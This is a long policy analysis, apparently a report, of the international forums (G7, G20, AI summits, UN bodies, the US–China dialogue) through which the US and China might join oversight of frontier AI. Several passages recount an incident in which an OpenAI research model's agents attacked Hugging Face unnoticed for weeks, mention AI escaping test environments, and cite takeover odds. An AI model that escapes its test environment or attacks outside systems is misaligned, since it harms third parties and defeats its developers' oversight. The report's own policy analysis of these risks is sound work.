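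The sceptics' case is much stronger for models that developers use only inside their own companies. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so Europe had no sale to forbid. The EU could try to bar a company from selling its public models in Europe unless European inspectors can see its internal ones. That would probably take a new law, and the threat would be risky because Europe has few substitutes for the public models. Washington could also forbid the company to comply, and the June suspension showed how quickly Washington can act.

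Open-weight models from China are hard to regulate even as products. A developer that gives its model away has less to lose in Europe than one that charges for access, and the AI Office can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Could democracies start without China?

Amodei thinks democracies can agree on standards before they reach an understanding with China, and this may be the best objection to the ministry's claim. A coalition that included the United States would cover every developer that led Epoch AI's index up to the end of 2025, and at least 72% of the computing power. It could require tests of internal models because the American government has authority over the companies that build them, and it could have required tests of OpenAI's research model. Effective oversight of today's most capable systems therefore needs the United States far more than China.

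A coalition of democracies would need the United States. Without it, the coalition could still set useful common rules for products, but it would have almost no frontier developers of its own to inspect.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues against starting with a closed group of countries, in response to an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies share chips with one another and restrict their rivals' access. Ryan argues that inspectors have to see where the risks are, "not only where political trust already resides", and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He admits that inspections can be very hard to agree on, and takes this as a reason to start early. Talks on biological weapons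 inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after years of work.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and China didn't join until 1992, so a useful agreement can begin with an important country missing. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two leading nuclear powers, were in it from the start. China's position in AI today is closer to the Soviet Union's position in nuclear weapons in 1970 than to China's own at that time.

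A coalition can't inspect Chinese companies, though it can set conditions for Chinese products sold in its markets and make chips scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it loses access to foreign memory chips. That would slow Chinese developers, but nobody outside China would know any more about what they were building.

### Would American rules slow China too?

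The AI Futures Project argues that even a unilateral US slowdown could be useful. If American models were less advanced, Chinese developers would gain less by copying them through distillation or stealing them. There is some evidence that these developers rely on American work. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American models' output. They also rely on foreign hardware. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

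Today's gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much an American slowdown would slow China, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capabilities into a home-grown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the home-grown part is large, China would keep advancing while the United States waited, and the gap would close, but if it is small, China would slow down too. Better protection against distillation would shrink the part that comes from the United States, and they think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to fix.

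The AI Futures Project has given illustrative figures for how much the United States might reduce the risk alone, though it is very unsure of them. In its example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. American regulation that still kept the country ahead of China might reduce this to around 40%. Many researchers would find both figures far too high. The group wants the United States to act first, but even in its own example American action removes less than half of the danger, and it wants domestic pacing of AI development to become international as early as possible.

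American rules of this kind would close the biggest gap in the AI Act, because they would cover what happens inside American companies before a product exists. European officials would still depend on the US government to write and enforce them, which supports the half of the ministry's claim that concerns the US.

### A reason to wait?

"Not without the US and China" can also give Berlin a reason to do nothing until both countries act, whether or not the ministry intended that.

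Whether Germany should wait for the US and China depends on what it wants to oversee. The EU can already enforce its own law on products sold in Europe, and a Chinese or American signature would add little. But the ministry is right that Europe can't oversee models inside foreign companies on its own, and nobody can oversee those inside Chinese companies without the Chinese government's cooperation.

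Someone has to develop the inspection tools before the US and China can use them, and that work doesn't require either country's consent. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification, and Germany has just founded one. Germany could pay for a testbed like Lucid Computing's, or help work out how to count chips, since German companies supply the chipmaking industry.

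This kind of work could raise the chance that someone notices cheating. With the example's first set of numbers, a chance of detection just over one in three was enough. American and Chinese companies might also accept European inspectors more readily than each other's, although Beijing would hardly see a NATO member as neutral.

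## Could the G7 or another forum bring both countries in?

The G7, the only forum the ministry named, includes the United States but not China. Its members could agree on rules for the American companies that build most frontier models, but they have no authority over Chinese developers and have mostly discussed China as a rival. Several other forums include both countries but can't bind them either, and the Trump administration has rejected governing AI through global bodies.

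### What the G7 can do about AI

The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff. It has no formal powers and mainly coordinates policy and exchanges views, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Its members can still take common positions, ask companies to follow voluntary codes and have their agencies share information. A common position becomes binding only when a member writes it into its own law, and US law matters most for frontier models.

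The G7's best-known work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which its members started in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code already covered much of what people demanded in September 2026, such as testing models before release, monitoring for incidents afterwards and protecting model weights from theft. But it is voluntary, and there are no penalties for companies that ignore it.

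Since February 2025, developers have been able to report on how they follow the code by answering a common questionnaire. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, and 31 had answered a revised version by October 2026, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). A "Friends Group" of governments that support the process had 66 countries and regions in March, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), and 70 by August. China was not among its founding members.

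A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, and a developer embarrassed by a gap in its answers may do better. But the companies answer for themselves and can report only what they know. OpenAI did not understand for weeks what its own agents were doing, so no questionnaire would have revealed their behavior.

Germany has done some useful technical work in the G7. The group's cybersecurity agencies credited Germany and Italy with negotiating a list of minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials", published in mid-May (G7, 2026). Such a document lists an AI system's components, so users can quickly check whether the system contains one with a newly discovered flaw. It would help a hospital or a bank more than it would help anyone trying to contain a frontier model.

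The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. They praised the revised questionnaire and agreed to start discussions on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, according to a summary by Japan's communications ministry (総務省, *Ｇ７デジタル・技術大臣会合について*, 2026). This work is necessary because if an American and a European tester measure the same danger in different ways, neither government can tell whether the other's "acceptable" means the same as its own.

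### What the leaders agreed in Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The US order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models had come three days earlier, so much of the talk about AI was about access.

About a dozen technology executives joined the leaders on the last day. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI and that Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might let selected countries or companies get around the American restrictions. One purpose would be to strengthen cyber defences against rivals like China, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by techpartner.news.

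The G7 leaders put much less in writing. At his closing press conference, French President Emmanuel Macron listed nine joint statements on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, none of them mainly about AI (Macron, *G7*, 2026). The main passage on frontier models is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). There, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice.

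That group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. They are well placed to judge whether a model could break into a payment system, but less obviously whether a developer can keep control of its own agents, an issue the paragraph does not mention.

Bitter (2026) is more positive about the summit in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, arguing that the substance of its digital commitments made up for their small number. He quotes an agreement on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Macron's list contains no statement on AI, so the quotation presumably comes from a text on another subject, perhaps the one on protecting children online. The leaders issued no joint declaration on access to American models, according to dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*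 (2026).

Macron announced that "a number of democracies" would build a platform over the following months to set common standards and share what they learned about security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. He wanted frontier models better regulated partly to keep them out of the hands of authoritarian regimes, which makes the platform an odd place to seek China's cooperation.

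Merz's hope for co-ordination with Washington suggests that Germany wanted access above all. *A strong sign of unity* (2026), the German Federal Government's summary of his closing remarks, is mostly about Ukraine, Iran and economic imbalances. Its final sentence mentions closer cooperation on AI alongside critical raw materials.

### A precedent for inviting China

Four days before the summit, Macron had held a videoconference with the G7, its partner countries and China. He called it the first of its kind in more than 20 years. It covered global economic imbalances, such as China's excess industrial capacity and the American deficits. In their later declaration on geopolitical questions, the leaders of the G7 (2026), including Trump, welcomed the meeting and noted that China had taken part.

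So the G7 can talk to China without making it a member. Germany could ask for a similar call to bring the US and China into one conversation about AI, which would require very little.

But trade suits this format better than frontier AI. Every large economy publishes trade figures, and each side has complaints that the other can answer. With AI, the G7 would be asking China to discuss model safety while several G7 members were trying to deny it access to the best models. Beijing might reasonably ask what it would get in return. A first call would probably have to be limited to a threat both sides fear, such as criminals using a downloadable model to attack banks.

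Bitter notes that the G7's framework "excludes China altogether" and thinks this casts doubt on the framework's claim to universal legitimacy. The criticism is fair if G7 rules are meant to apply worldwide, but weaker if they are meant only for American developers.

### The digital ministers' meeting in October

The policy the German ministry described came closest to producing a result on 20 October, when the G7's digital ministers met online. Germany and the United States took part. France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models, which 春夏冬 describes in detail from the Japanese government's translation.

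The statement covers two groups of risks. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage of development, including before a model reaches the market. They also saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents.

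This goes well beyond the leaders' paragraph from June and closely fits the German statement of 14 September. Unintended behaviour leading to a loss of control resembles what the spokesperson called a completely new threat. Measures at every stage could in principle cover a research model that a company never intends to sell, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. As 春夏冬 observes, the ministers were discussing how to manage the technology across borders rather than whether to stop developing it, which was also Berlin's position.

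Still, Germany seems to deserve little credit for the meeting. France ran it, and Macron had announced further ministerial work in June, before the Hugging Face incident and three months before the German statement. German officials may have pushed for the passage on loss of control, but the published accounts don't show who proposed it.

A chair's statement is also weaker than a joint declaration, because the host issues it and the other governments need not agree with all of it. This one places no duties on companies. Its most ambitious idea, which the ministers considered only as an option, is a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier models, including during serious, fast-moving incidents. The G7 now splits that work between four groups, which deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. A group above them would be useful in another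 incident like July's.

The ministers planned to rely on existing tools and bodies, such as the Hiroshima questionnaire, the OECD and international standards organisations. They also stressed the G7's "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the meeting only for the session on protecting young people, not for the discussion of frontier AI.

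The G7 finance ministers met in Bangkok on 15 October. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the next day that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. The exercises had no date yet, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France on 1 January 2027. The country that holds the presidency sets the agenda, decides how often the working groups meet and chooses the guests. If France has not set up the high-level group by then, the group's future will depend largely on the United States.

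An American chair could hurt Germany's plan by letting the October work lapse or by turning it into a scheme for selling American AI to friendly countries. The trusted partners idea could easily become such a scheme. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI.

More hopefully, Trump could invite China to a G7 session on AI if he wanted to show off a deal with Xi Jinping, and the Europeans would find it hard to object. He said at the G7 summit in June 2025 that he wouldn't mind China joining the group, and he has since begun discussing AI with Beijing directly. Germany has little control over the outcome. It is next expected to chair the G7 in 2029, which is a long time to wait at the present speed of AI development.

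### Forums that include China

| Forum | United States | China | What it can produce | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Member, chair in 2027 | Outside | Common positions, voluntary codes | Member |
| AI summits | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Signed in all three years | Declarations, company pledges | Signed in all three years |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against appointing the panel | Voted in favour | Scientific reports, debate | Helped negotiate the pact behind them |
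| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Wary of Chinese-led bodies | Proposed it | Left open in the proposal | No known commitment |
| G20 | Member, chair in 2026 | Member | Declarations, tasks for expert bodies | Member |

The AI summits came closest to what the German ministry wants at their first meeting, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Germany, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories promised little beyond further talks, but they agreed on what the problem was. The meeting also led to an international scientific report on AI safety under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including the same three, nominated advisers for the report.

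At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Most were American, but Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu also signed. Zhipu is now called Z.ai, and its GLM-5.2 model later helped Hugging Face analyse the attack. No one enforces the pledge, but it shows that a Chinese company will sign the same safety text as OpenAI and Anthropic when signing does not oblige it to give foreigners access.

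The summits then moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China and Germany, signed a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and US Vice President JD Vance warned Europe in his speech against excessive regulation. In New Delhi a year later, the United States and China again both signed, but the declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments were voluntary. Kratsios dismissed global governance at this summit.

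The US and China seem to sign the same text mostly when it commits them to nothing. The Bletchley Declaration is a partial exception, since governments don't lightly sign a text that contains the word "catastrophic". But a different American administration signed it, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident has since made the subject much less hypothetical. The next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in 2027, could return to frontier risks if enough governments ask for it, and Germany could be one of them.

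The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report every year on the opportunities and risks of AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the findings. It set the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or inspect anyone, and both deal only with non-military AI.

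The United States let the resolution pass by consensus, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favor. China often presents the UN as the proper place for AI governance, and it gave up nothing in the vote, because the panel has no access to Chinese laboratories. Germany's main contribution was to lead, with Namibia, the negotiations on the 2024 Pact for the Future, whose annex on digital policy called for both bodies.

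The panel could still be useful if American officials read reports that their government voted against. If scientists from both countries described the same danger in the same report, they might help create a shared fear of accidents. But an annual report is a slow way to do this when models change every few months.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai, where the body would probably be based. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, an argument aimed mostly at developing countries that fear being left out. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan whose aims included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The United States seems very unlikely to join an organisation that China designed and hosts. Germany might also hesitate, since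 membership could make it harder to become one of Washington's trusted partners.

### A board like the one for banks

The G20 deserves more attention in this debate. Germany, the United States and China are all full members, and neither Washington nor Beijing regards it as the other's creation. The United States chairs it in 2026, and leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December. A treaty on frontier AI models is unlikely to result, because the G20 needs consensus for almost every decision and Washington put reducing regulatory burdens near the top of the year's agenda.

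But the G20 has already created the kind of body that might suit AI. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it set up the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators from 24 countries agree on standards for banks and review one another's compliance. Its recommendations are not legally binding. China, the US and Germany are all members.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who once chaired the Financial Stability Board, said in September that a global "technology stability" body modelled on it would make sense. On 22 September, eight days after the German statement, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed such a board with his G7 counterparts that day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. He had raised AI safety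 with other G20 countries the previous Friday.

Carney's proposal is more concrete than anything in the reports of Germany's statement, and it came from a middle-sized ally with no more power over the US or China than Germany has. If the German government means what its spokesperson said about oversight, this is the obvious proposal for it to support.

National supervisors examine banks, using legal powers and decades of practice, and the Financial Stability Board helps them agree on how to do it. Most countries have no such supervisor for frontier models, which is a serious gap in the plan for a similar technology board. If the board tested models itself, China and the United States would have to let an international team examine their companies' models. A board that only compared national testers' methods and findings would be far easier to create, and China might join it. Solomon seems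 to want a board that does its own testing, and it is unclear whether he wants China in it.

### Testing institutes and bilateral talks

National AI testers already have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Members compare ways of testing models and run joint exercises. In October, the G7's digital ministers named it as one of the bodies they wanted to use.

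France was a founding member, but Germany had no institute at the time and took part only through the EU. Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute could give it a seat of its own. German testers would then see early how their American and British colleagues measure dangerous abilities, and a small institute with borrowed staff could learn a lot from that. China is not in the network, although several Chinese research institutions formed a loose counterpart in early 2025.

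Contact between testers is probably the easiest way to involve China, because testers can compare methods without handing over a model. For example, two teams could agree on how to check whether an agent can escape a test environment, and each could then run the check in its own country. But no American agency will want to share tests of offensive hacking with Beijing, because a good one is effectively a set of instructions for breaking into computer systems.

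Germany's direct exchanges with China have been about industry. In 2024, then transport and digital minister Volker Wissing signed declarations of intent on connected driving and on moving data across borders, both of which matter to German carmakers. The two governments could use these contacts to discuss frontier AI if both wanted to, but there seems to be no public German–Chinese channel on the subject. Germany has talked with Washington mainly about access to models.

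### What Germany did after 14 September

Germany's clearest follow-up to the ministry's statement was taking part in the G7 meeting of 20 October. Germany seems not to have publicly proposed since then a body or meeting that would include both the United States and China, or to have publicly answered Canada's idea.

Wildberger has kept talking about AI, mostly about Europe's weakness. In September he warned that Germany was becoming more dependent on American companies, according to *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI* (2026), and on 19 November he repeated his call to catch up. These speeches show what he wants people to hear, but the foreign ministry or the chancellery may be doing more in private than they suggest.

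Digital Minister Wildberger wanted to convey enthusiasm for AI at the government's Digital Summit in Berlin in early November. *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026), a critical report for the Catholic news agency KNA, says the event was almost entirely about AI. It says the organisers either did not invite civil society groups or placed them in side events. In his keynote, Wildberger divided people into "Team Yes", which he said he belonged to, and "Team No". By Menhard's account, Team No included people who point to the risks of AI or doubt that it does what its makers promise. The speech was about getting German companies and offices to use AI, and he may not have had frontier models in mind. But his ministry had warned seven weeks earlier of AI that escapes its test environment, which would put the ministry's spokesperson in Team No by that definition.

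## What have Washington and Beijing said and done?

Neither government welcomed the call for a slowdown, and neither seems to have replied to Germany in public. But they were already planning AI talks with each other. Within two weeks of the German statement, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and they discussed AI again in November. They have not agreed to any oversight of AI, and no European government takes part in the talks.

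### "Very negative forces"

Trump reacted first, on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. Reporters at Trump's golf course in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He added, "We could put guardrails," but said "a lot of very negative forces" were raising the subject and predicting things that "won't happen".

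Trump didn't say who the forces were. He may have meant the chief executives, or people like Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic that week and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Trump also called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Not all of Trump's advisers were as dismissive of working with others. Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in February, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent the weekend after Trump's remark in talks with Chinese officials, focused on setting up the incident channel, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Although the administration opposed slowing down, it had also introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models in early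 August, the details of which remained unclear.

### Who called it a Cold War tactic?

On 14 September, Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, published *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* ("China sees proposal to slow AI development as a 'Cold War tactic'"). The article attributes that phrase to a commentary in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. The headline goes further than the article, as it did in the agency's report on Germany.

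The Global Times called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. The government's own reply was milder. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

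Sources disagree on whether China's commerce ministry also responded to the essay. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that it did, but Castillo and Chan write that the ministry was answering a different accusation. The week before, the FBI and two other US agencies had said that Chinese developers were making "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. The ministry called this groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

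The newspaper's criticism of the essay was partly fair. Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. A Chinese reader could reasonably object to an offer of cooperation on those terms. But containment does not seem to be the essay's main purpose, since its first step, placing evaluators inside the companies, applies to Anthropic and its American rivals.

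The Global Times also argued, according to Anadolu Agency, that shutting China out of AI innovation would markedly increase the risk of losing control of the technology. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. These statements are some evidence that Beijing shares the worry about AI risks, though it disagrees about who should give up what.

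Trump thought warnings about AI helped China, while the Global Times thought they helped the United States. Both governments would have to drop that suspicion before either would choose to slow its AI development.

None of this was a response to Germany. Trump spoke a day before the ministry did. Guo was answering a question about Amodei's essay, and he almost certainly spoke before the Berlin remarks reached the news agencies, since Castillo and Chan's report of his reply appeared just before noon Berlin time. Neither government appears to have replied publicly since, which is not surprising because the ministry had sent them no proposal.

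### When did the dialogue begin?

The Biden administration pursued official AI talks with China before the Trump administration did. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold them, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second meeting. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

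The current dialogue goes back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Guo announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced anything. When asked about guardrails, Trump had only told Fox News, "We talked about it."

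By July the two governments were planning a meeting on AI for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Expectations were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) quotes one person who thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favored modest talks in which officials would exchange technical advice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, rather than negotiate anything like an arms control treaty. They would have excluded export controls and open models from the talks. They also wanted each side to send both senior officials and technical experts, because the Geneva meeting had stalled.

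The first exchange seems to have taken place during trade talks on the weekend of 19–20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as candid, in-depth and constructive, which are standard diplomatic terms. Putting AI on a trade agenda involves senior people quickly, but it also leaves the subject to a finance minister who has to settle soybeans and tariffs on the same trip.

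### Washington, September

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. According to *白宫* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian agency Sputnik, he told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and should not guard against each other. Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two should keep talking. He also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

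The White House published the results late on Friday in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council released its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both, and they are nearly the same. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that AI was one item in a long list that also included tariffs, Iran's nuclear programme and tolls on international waterways.

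The White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, a term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout the passage. The difference mostly reflects Trump's taste, but it could cause confusion because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. An official deciding whether to report an "SI incident" would need to know that the term also covers today's models.

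Two days after the Chinese text came out, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The tone was friendlier than Guo's two weeks earlier, though Guo was responding to a company executive, not the American president.

### Shenzhen, November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences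 with China. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contains no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of 2026. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). His statement was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

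China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's call, while the agreement it reports is an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so the quotation records China's position rather than an American promise.

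The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

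Bessent's version would go well beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments put the 2024 understanding in writing, while Bessent's version appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that an officer once approved the software, and "major" is just as vague.

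Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue no later than November. The accounts of Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation, but it is unclear whether officials also held a working session.

| Point | On the American side | On the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written, September | Written, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written, September | Written, September |
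| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation | No known statement |
| AI under human control | Bessent's speech, as a topic for the dialogue | Written, as Xi's own words |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent on television | No known written confirmation |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | No known written confirmation |

### What the incident channel could do

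Berkowitz writes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum that specified the equipment, the cable route and who would maintain what. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

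Nobody has yet said publicly who will staff the AI channel, what kind of incident would justify an alert or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Negotiators may have settled some of these points privately, since governments don't usually publish the working details of a crisis line.

It could still be valuable. If agents from an American company's test broke into a Chinese bank, the bank would probably assume an attack, as Hugging Face did in July, and Beijing might suspect the US government. A quick message from Washington admitting the accident could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. Beijing would be more likely to believe it if the two sides had already exchanged messages about smaller incidents.

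But in July Washington would have had nothing to send for more than a week, because OpenAI had not recognised its own agents' attack. The channel would work much better if each country also required its developers to monitor their tests and report problems quickly. Neither of the two September texts includes such a proposal.

### Does this meet Germany's condition?

The ministry said effective international oversight would need the United States and China to take part. The two countries are now taking part in a dialogue, which is more than a sceptic would have predicted on 14 September, when Trump was complaining of negative forces and Guo of fearmongering. The German government had no visible role in the dialogue, which Beijing had announced four months before the ministry spoke.

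An exchange of views sets no rules for companies and involves no inspections, so it is not oversight in either sense the news agencies used when reporting the German remark. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects comes closest. Shared testing methods could later give the two governments a basis for common limits, but they have not yet publicly agreed even on what counts as a frontier model.

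Limits on frontier models that bound only the United States and China would still cover most of the German ministry's concerns, because those two countries develop most of the models. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the important limits on nuclear weapons between themselves because they owned nearly all of the weapons. Other countries could join an AI agreement later or benefit without joining.

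Still, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would serve those two governments first. They could adopt rules that protect their own banks and armies but not other countries', and they could agree to keep incidents secret. Global oversight would give other countries some way to learn of accidents that might harm them, even if they build no frontier models.

### No seat for Europe

The published AI passages mention no third country. Europe is not part of the dialogue, and neither government has promised to pass alerts on to other countries. If an AI agent from an American or Chinese laboratory got into a German hospital's computer systems, Germany would have no right to a warning under these arrangements, even if Washington and Beijing were already discussing the case.

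In 1986, Swedish workers noticed radiation from the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union admitted it had happened. Within months, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others that a nuclear accident might affect. The convention, which includes countries with no reactors, is a good precedent for doing better on AI. A similar agreement for AI would suit Germany well and would require much less of Washington and Beijing than inspections would.

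Meanwhile, the AI Office should receive incident reports from both Chinese and American developers that sell their most advanced models in Europe, though those reports may not cover models that a company keeps to itself. Washington might also share warnings with its allies informally, but Europe can hardly count on that after the June suspension.

### Chips, open models and trust

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the main difficulty to Castillo and Chan. If the United States wants China's help with frontier AI safety while restricting China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

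MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping AI safety separate from disputes such as chip exports. Two countries can tell each other how to stop an AI agent from escaping without agreeing on who may buy which chips, and both are safer for it. Events since September partly support this view. The dispute over distillation was at its height two weeks before the two governments agreed on the dialogue. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Xi still met Trump.

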